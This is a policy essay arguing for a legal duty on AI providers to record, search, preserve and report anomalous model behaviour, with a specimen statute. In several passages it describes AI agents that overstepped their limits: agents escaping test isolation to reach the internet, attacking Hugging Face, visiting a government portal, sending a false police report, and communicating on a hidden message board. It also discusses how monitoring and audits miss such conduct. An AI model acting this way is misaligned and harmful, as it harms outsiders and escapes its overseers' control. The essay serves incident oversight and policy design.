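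The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four, because owners could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they faced punishment. It did not question the duty to keep the register. The police could still use a subpoena, which an owner could challenge, or get a warrant for a surprise inspection. If they suspected that an owner might alter the register, they could guard it while waiting for a decision.

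The same approach would suit AI logs. A regulator could order a provider to preserve a log immediately, then let the provider contest the demand to hand it over. The Court has allowed easier inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing. It refused to add hotels to that group, and AI developers would be hard to include because they do not need a licence.

In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal trial judge, Paul Engelmayer, temporarily blocked a city law that required bulk reporting by home-rental websites. The websites had to submit monthly data on every rental in New York, including hosts' names, addresses and fees, to help the city find illegal rentals. Engelmayer found that the law probably violated the companies' Fourth Amendment rights, largely because it demanded so many records without requiring the city to show any reason to suspect a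 particular host. The city and Airbnb settled in 2020 on narrower reports every three months.

One trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts, but it is a warning against any law requiring providers to send the state all their logs or all automated flags every month. A report of one confirmed anomaly is much easier to defend because it concerns a specific event and needs only the relevant records.

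In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a week of a person's phone location records from the phone company. Conversations with a chatbot often reveal more about a person than location records do, so a government that collected them in bulk could expect legal challenges from users as well as providers.

### The New York Times and the ChatGPT logs

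In a copyright dispute, a court has already ordered an AI company to keep and hand over conversations on a very large scale. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. It wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that the chatbot reproduced its work.

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had deleted themselves. The order covered consumer accounts and many business customers' API traffic, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

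In October 2025, Wang issued an order ending OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted data as of 26 September, about four and a half months after the duty began. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving logs from accounts the newspapers had identified.

The newspapers had meanwhile asked for the conversations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a partisan account, puts their initial demand at 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute narrowed to a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

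Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 7 November 2025. OpenAI told the court that 99.99 per cent of the conversations were irrelevant to the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant ones. On 2 December Wang refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, since the company would remove identifying details and a court order would restrict access to what remained.

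OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected this, and that Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes him as finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the material's relevance. OpenAI complied, with controls meant to stop the newspapers from copying irrelevant conversations.

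In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She postponed deciding whether to penalise OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the court dismissed some of the newspaper's claims in August, and in October granted a motion about a study whose funding the plaintiffs' lawyers had not disclosed. The central copyright question was still undecided in late November.

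These orders bind only the parties to the lawsuit, but they weaken the claim that companies can't keep or share conversations on this scale. They also show how broad a preservation duty becomes when nobody knows which conversations will matter, and the same problem arises with anomalies. A statute could do better by setting limits before an incident puts pressure on a judge to order everything kept. It could limit how long logs are kept, which types of system are covered and who may read the logs.

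The sample also shows that OpenAI still had many consumer conversations that were almost three years old. ChatGPT normally saves a conversation in the user's account until the user deletes it. A retention duty would therefore intrude most on people who delete their chats, and on businesses whose traffic the provider would otherwise erase within 30 days.

### What each compromise would miss

The least intrusive compromise is to delete text quickly unless an alarm is triggered. European law already allows rapid preservation in some criminal cases, and the American 90-day rule works similarly. This approach would have been enough to preserve evidence of GPT-4o's flattery, which was obvious within days. It would fail whenever people notice a problem after the deletion date, as the hotel's guests did when they arrived six weeks later. Automated alarms would save some of these logs, but a detector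 is least likely to flag behaviour nobody has imagined.

A provider could instead keep a record of what agents do and delete the users' text. Tool calls, permissions, results and outgoing connections, kept for a year, would show an agent's visit to a government portal long afterwards. But the record would contain nothing about a chatbot that only talks. It would show that the hotel's agent had cancelled eleven bookings, but not whether the agent was following an instruction hidden in an email. It would also still contain personal data, because a tool call may include a guest's name or a search for an illness.

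Some harms become visible only across many ordinary actions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the example of an agent that screens applicants, interviews them and makes the final hiring decision. A bias might emerge only after a long time, or when someone compares many companies. A log of actions would show whom the agent rejected, but without the applications nobody could tell whether it had treated similar people differently.

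Redaction would let providers keep more of the text for longer. Replacing each name with a consistent code, such as "Guest 4", would preserve most of the sequence of events. However, redaction can remove the cause of the anomalous behaviour. If the hiring agent reacted to applicants' names or ages, a log without them would hide the bias. Even a harmless substitution makes the logged text differ from what the model received, so rerunning the model on it may give a different result.

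Redaction also protects people less than it seems to. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names. Reporters from the New York Times soon identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. Conversations with a chatbot are usually longer and more detailed than searches.

Inspecting text on the provider's premises would carry less risk than handing it over. Investigators would use the provider's computers, under supervision, and take away only their findings and the few extracts they needed. Anthropic's research programme already keeps raw conversations on the company's servers, though an incident investigator would need to read some of them. But inspection cannot recover what the provider has deleted, and it makes a fault spread thinly across several hosts harder to spot.

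| What the provider keeps | Hotel cancellations, noticed after six weeks | Flattering chatbot, noticed within days | Biased hiring agent, noticed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text for 30 days, longer after an alarm | Nothing, unless an alarm went off | Enough to investigate | Only the last month |
| Agents' actions for a year, no user text | What happened, but perhaps not why | Nothing useful | Decisions without the applications |
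| Redacted text for a year | Most of the evidence | Enough to investigate | Most of the evidence, unless redaction removed the cause |

None of these would reliably explain an anomaly noticed only months later, so providers have to keep some text for longer. For agents that can act on the outside world, the provider could encrypt the full text, keep it for a year and give an independent body one of the two keys needed to decrypt it. Under European case law, storing the text would still interfere with privacy even if nobody read it. But the interference would be less severe than with a log that staff could read at will, and the agent's ability to harm strangers is a stronger justification for it.

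For ordinary chatbots, a redacted sample would be easier to justify. Suppose a provider handles a billion conversations a day, one fault affects one in ten million, and the provider keeps a random one in a thousand for a year. The sample would contain about 37 examples of the fault, probably enough to study it. It would also contain 365 million conversations, 18 times as many as Wang first ordered OpenAI to produce, so even a small sampling rate needs strict rules on access. A strange conversation that happened only once would have a one in a thousand chance of being sampled, so it would almost certainly be lost unless someone reported it at the time. Legislators who want to protect privacy probably have to accept that loss.

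## The argument for a legal duty, premise by premise

A law that makes companies keep people's conversations and report on themselves needs a good justification. The usual case for one rests on six premises:

1. Providers can see anomalous behaviour that outsiders cannot.
2. Some anomalies come before serious harm.
3. Voluntary disclosure is late and partial.
4. A legal duty would bring out more information than it suppresses.
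5. A regulator could use what it receives.
6. The cost is proportionate.

If all six premises hold, lawmakers should require large providers to record anomalous behaviour and report the significant cases. If each premise were 90 per cent likely and independent of the others, the probability that all six hold would be only about 53 per cent. But several premises depend on how lawmakers write the duty, so careful drafting can improve those odds.

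### What the parties want

The most detailed proposal is GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara that the think tank published on 18 September 2026. Kara recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents that models cause in training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
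4. require more reliable attribution of agents
5. specify what data frontier developers must preserve
6. encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, wants a narrower duty. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) appeared in May, before the public knew of any of the year's break-ins. The paper separates *information sharing*, a continuing exchange that depends on trust, from *incident reporting*, a formal notice to an authority after a defined event. The Forum would generally leave near misses and odd signals to voluntary sharing, because a broad legal trigger could discourage companies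 from volunteering early warnings.

Forum members have had an agreement since March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to models and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says the agreement has led to concrete improvements at member firms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the details of its implementation were unclear. The Forum has so far piloted sharing only among its members, so a warning in late May would not necessarily have reached Hugging Face.

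Twenty organisations and five individuals asked the US Senate for much more on 16 September. Their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) calls for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states may exceed. The signatories include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They do not list incident reporting among their minimum demands, and they think transparency will fall short without binding standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, at least, used to ask for less. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), which it published, backed a federal hub for voluntary reports.

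*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) argues for such a hub. It proposes that NIST run it, because NIST sets standards and does not punish anyone. The reporting form would accept a lot of detail but require very little, and companies that contributed could get earlier or fuller access to the data. Google urged the government in March 2025 to "avoid overbroad disclosure requirements", according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*.

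The White House has taken both sides on whether reporting should be voluntary. The federal guidance of October 2026 is voluntary. It invites companies to share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency, and to tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. MeriTalk reported that Clayton wants the government informed without "holding people back". Yet his task force described reporting as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

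The parties now disagree less about whether to have a duty than about what it should cover. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September that disclosure and outside auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Anthropic's draft federal bill would make developers report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. The parties find it harder to agree on near misses and independent investigators.

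### Premise 1: providers can see what outsiders cannot

Several victims of the 2026 incidents did not notice them. Services Australia missed the visit to its Medicare portal, and the two companies that Anthropic managed to contact after its tests had not noticed anything either. In July, the Philadelphia police received a false report of a killing from a Claude agent, but they did not hear from Anthropic until early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

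Outsiders do find some cases. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems but could not tell which model was responsible, and a victim with weaker logs would know even less. Britain's AI Security Institute could watch the agents in its tests because it was running them.

Providers often don't see the anomalies either, which is a more awkward objection. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false police report, by Parnes's count. Providers hold the evidence but may not have looked at it. If the duty covered only what a company already knew, companies would have a reason not to read their logs.

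The law should therefore require providers to search for anomalous behaviour as well as report it. A provider could search its stored test runs every quarter, starting with connections to addresses outside the permitted list. Victims also need the right to make hosts and developers search their own records for a suspicious connection.

### Premise 2: some anomalies come before serious harm

OpenAI saw unauthorised internet access about six weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. This one example shows that some anomalies precede harm, but a reporting duty is justified only if regulators can learn something useful from near misses and other anomalies about the accidents that might follow.

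Safety engineers have argued about this since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published the claim that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many managers concluded that reducing the small events would reduce the large ones in proportion.

The evidence for that conclusion is poor. BP's refinery in Texas City had an improving injury rate before an explosion killed 15 workers there in 2005. An inquiry led by the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had wrongly treated the lower injury rate as evidence that its chemical processes were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so their number was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared American airlines in the 1990s and found that carriers with more non-fatal incidents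 did not have higher passenger death rates. If anything, their death rates were slightly lower.

Heinrich's other idea, that near misses and accidents share causes, has better support. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested it on British railway data in 2004. They sorted the causes into 21 types and found that only three differed significantly in frequency between near misses, events with damage, and events with injuries or deaths. This support is qualified and comes from one industry, but it suggests that investigators can learn about accidents by finding out why near misses happen, even if counting near misses doesn't help predict accidents.

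AI has caused few serious harms to compare anomalies with, so predictions about catastrophe have to rest on reasoning about mechanisms. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no incident the leading labs have recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. By his account, the main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully. Those differences are large, and nobody knows how likely they are to disappear in a future system.

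Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the agents "rogue". In a post quoted by Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she argued that people who use such terms fail to distinguish autonomy from a faulty reward function in a system doing its assigned task. The case for a duty holds even if she is right, because other developers may have built the same faulty reward into their own training and would want to know about it.

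A near miss can also make people less careful. In experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, people who learned of an earlier narrow escape tended to take more risk, apparently because the good outcome reassured them. Google treated Gemini's break-ins as reassuring when it stressed that the model had stopped. Someone outside the company should therefore read the evidence too.

A duty built on this premise would apply to certain kinds of event, such as an agent crossing a limit or disabling a monitor, and would require providers to explain the mechanism behind each one. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) sensibly proposes that the list of reportable events cover those most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. It adds that some types of event will matter less once people understand them, so the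 regulator needs the power to amend the list.

### Premise 3: voluntary disclosure is late and partial

Manifold Security has collected 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24 per cent of the incidents and the exact model and version in 12 per cent.

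Manifold sells security products, so it benefits if companies worry about agents. The 70 days include any time before the company noticed, and some causes may be missing because nobody has found them. A list of public incidents is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out every case that a company has kept quiet. Parnes, whose company also sells security, counts roughly 30 accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, compared with a personal tally of over 80. Neither set of figures is precise, but both fit the delays in the better-documented cases.

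The summer also produced good examples of voluntary disclosure. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after making the connection, and Anthropic published its first three cases a week after it began to search. California's 15-day deadline would not have made either company disclose sooner. But Arnold and Llerena observe that a company that volunteers information gets more scrutiny than one that is less cooperative. OpenAI published a 37-page report in August, and California sued it in November. The lawsuit was over the hacking risks, not the report, but a cautious lawyer at a rival company might still advise silence. A duty that binds every large provider reduces the advantage of keeping quiet.

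Voluntary reports are also hard to compare. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It recommends combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public.

A standard form would help with both delay and omissions. It should require the exact model version and the dates when the agent acted, when the action was detected and when those affected were told. For the false police report, these would be 18 July, late September and early October, which shows that most of the delay came from slow detection. The form should also let a company write "cause unknown", so that it has no excuse to delay the report while it looks for the cause.

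### Premise 4: a duty would bring out more than it suppresses

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a legal obligation to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Such an obligation may also change what people write down because, as Hoefer notes, a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

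Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 significant anomalies occur in a year. Without a duty, developers detect 50 and disclose a fifth of those, so outsiders learn of 10. With a duty, developers search less hard and detect only 30, but they disclose four-fifths of those, so the regulator learns of 24. The premise holds on this measure, and would hold until detection fell to about 12.

But in the same example, developers now miss 20 anomalies they would have found before and perhaps repaired. A duty can therefore increase disclosure and still leave the models less safe. The premise is too weak as people usually state it, and a good duty has to keep developers from detecting fewer anomalies.

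Minimum recording rules are the main way to stop a provider from avoiding reports by not writing things down, because they require it to keep the log whether or not anything odd has happened. Arnold and Llerena make the same point about risk assessments. If a company has to report only what it finds in an assessment, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company is better off skipping it. For the same reason, the penalty for a missing log should be higher than the penalty for the behaviour it would have recorded.

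Audits can then check whether companies are reporting what their logs contain, but random checks often miss rare events. Suppose a developer has hidden ten anomalies among 100,000 test runs. An auditor who reads 1,000 runs at random has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the auditor first scans for runs with internet access, and the 2,000 runs found include all ten anomalies, reading 1,000 of those at random raises the chance to about 99.9 per cent. Auditors should therefore choose runs by risk and add a smaller random sample to look for anomalies that such scans would miss.

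A safe harbour gives companies a reason to cooperate. Kolt and colleagues suggest modelling one on environmental and financial regulation. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company can escape the punitive part of a penalty if it finds its own violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days and repairs it. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes violations that a company finds through legally required monitoring. Copying that condition would leave AI providers with almost no protection, because searching their logs would be compulsory. An AI safe harbour should instead reward prompt and complete reports.

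Nobody has yet tested such a safe harbour on AI developers, so GovAI's word "piloting" is appropriate. A safe harbour would also offer developers little protection from private lawsuits. One compromise is to bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them obtain the underlying logs through a court.

The Frontier Model Forum fears that companies will share less information with each other if sharing can trigger a legal obligation. Lawmakers can limit that risk by putting the reporting duty only on the company whose model or service was involved. A rival that hears about a near miss through the Forum would not have to report it.

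### Premise 5: a regulator could use what it receives

The Forum also warns that broad definitions would produce so many reports that the important ones would be lost. The false-alarm arithmetic supports this for automated flags, but confirmed incidents are much rarer. If all 80 or so cases in Parnes's tally had happened within four months, a regulator would have received about one every day and a half, which a small office could handle. Requiring reports of near misses as well could change that, since at Heinrich's ratio of 300 to one, 80 incidents would come with 24,000 near misses. We have no reason to expect exactly that ratio in AI, but it shows how quickly a regulator could fall behind.

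*Tiered triggers* deal with volume by setting different deadlines for different events. A House bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has some of this structure, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The Department of Commerce would designate the models covered, and their developers would report dangerous activity within seven days and add details later. Dangerous activity includes a model's attempts, even failed ones, to evade oversight or resist shutdown. The department would have to inform congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours.

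Arnold and Llerena would let companies report many less urgent events periodically. They suggest that events like the Hugging Face attack may allow a more relaxed timetable, which seems too lenient while stolen credentials might still work. Their fallback is better. The company would send a simple notice at once and a fuller report after containing the problem.

Expertise is scarcer than time. Kolt and colleagues call the ability to receive and act on such information a new "muscle" that governments will need to grow. Participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May, which drew more than 400 people, noted that incidents are hard to reproduce and asked for common report formats and better preservation of evidence (ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). NIST now plans to revise its guidance on incident response and examine how logging should change,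 according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The White House task force has also asked Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to design a process for labs to flag incidents. None of these preparations supplies staff who can read a thousand transcripts.

An independent investigator could supply those skills for the few cases that need them. CSET proposes a permanent agency for this, like those that exist for transport. It would be quicker for the regulator to appoint groups such as METR, set their questions and the period they examine, and guarantee them access to the model. The regulator should also provide the computing power, so that investigators don't rely on credits from the company they are examining. Ziosi and colleagues say that early choices, including how to triage incident information, will shape California's system for years.

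Leaks are a risk because reports may describe weaknesses that attackers could use. To reduce that risk, Kolt and colleagues propose *differential disclosure*, in which each recipient gets only the details it needs. They also propose sharing safety information only with developers that contribute their own. That rule makes sense in a voluntary scheme, but under a legal duty it could exclude small companies that have nothing to report and still need a warning.

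The reports are wasted if officials keep too much of them secret. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for limiting how far officials may share what they learn about a company's internal use of models, since the federal government is better placed to deal with national security. *the first 72 hours after a frontier ai incident*, a forum post from August, suggests that officials should justify secrecy by naming a specific risk and review it later. For most faults, the regulator could share a test for the problem and keep the rest of the report confidential.

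### Premise 6: the cost is proportionate

Croxton and colleagues estimated that their voluntary hub would cost the federal government $10–25 million a year. They also note that a mandatory programme for cyber incidents at critical infrastructure received $73.9 million in fiscal year 2024. Neither figure includes the companies' own costs. Storing text is cheap, but investigating anomalies takes engineers who could be doing other work.

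Suppose, for illustration, that the regulator costs $75 million a year and developers together spend another $75 million. If the duty's only benefit were to prevent a $1 billion disaster, it would have to reduce the yearly chance of one by 15 percentage points to pay for itself, which is implausible. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of 0.15 percentage points would be enough. The argument that the duty is worth its cost therefore depends either on very large harms, whose probability nobody can measure, or on many smaller benefits, such as earlier warnings to victims and fixes that spread between companies.

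A size threshold would spare small firms the cost. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's framework would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. If ten companies split the hypothetical $75 million equally, each would pay $7.5 million, or 1.5 per cent of yearly AI revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

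Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House AI task force, has warned that slowing American AI would not stop rival countries (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). This is a better argument against compulsory pauses than against reports, because a company can usually file a report and continue training. Kupor also wants companies to notify the government of problems and officials to verify the companies' claims. Reports could still slow development indirectly if they alarmed the public, but the public would be reacting to what the models had done.

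Losing state laws may be a greater drawback of a federal duty than its financial cost. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on incident reporting and outside evaluation, and the FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The signatories of the September letter oppose giving up strong state laws for weaker federal standards. A federal duty with a high threshold could leave the public knowing less than an improved state law would. Congress could avoid this by setting a minimum that states may exceed, and should review the duty after about three years to see how many reports led to repairs.

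### A specimen duty

The draft below would apply to large developers and hosts and cover training, evaluation, internal use and public deployment. The time limits are judgement calls.

1. **Record.** Keep full activity logs of the provider's own tests, and of agents that can act on the outside world, for one year. Keep a redacted sample of other conversations.
2. **Search.** Examine automated flags within 14 days, and search stored test runs every quarter for actions outside their permitted scope.
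3. **Preserve.** On suspecting a significant anomaly or an incident, copy the logs, the model version and the affected systems before repairing them.
4. **Notify.** Tell the regulator and anyone at risk within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to think that a model has endangered an outsider, whatever the cause. Report any other significant anomaly, including a near miss, to the regulator within seven days of confirming it.
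5. **Explain.** Send the known facts and a repair plan within 30 days, then updates until the regulator closes the case. The regulator may appoint independent investigators with access to the logs and the model.
6. **Protect and share.** Reduce penalties for prompt and complete reports, but not compensation for victims. The regulator publishes its findings and gives other developers a test for the same fault.

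The hotel's agent harmlessly copies its notes into an empty folder every night. Suppose an automated flag alerts an engineer at the developer to the copying. The system card does not mention it, and the engineer doesn't know the cause. The developer must keep the log and investigate, but it doesn't have to report the copying, because the agent has permission to use the folder and nobody is at risk. Three weeks later, the engineer finds that the copying stops in a version trained without one exercise on saving work. She records this and closes the file, which an auditor may later read.

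If she had found other agents reading the notes and acting on them, the folder would have become a channel that the hotel did not know about and could not control, and the seven-day period would have started.

In late May, OpenAI observed a real case of a boundary crossed in testing. The unauthorised internet access broke a limit on the tests and weakened the isolation that kept outsiders safe. The duty would have required a report by early June, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would also have had to copy the system its agents were misusing before reinstalling it on 6 July, which would have saved the agents' messages. A search at the end of June might have found the visit to the Medicare portal, and Services Australia would then have heard about it within a day.

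It is less certain that the report would have prevented the attack. In July, OpenAI's leaders did not understand what the message board meant, and an official reading a short notice in June could have missed it too. But the official would have had good reason to ask which outside addresses the agents had reached and whether they still could.
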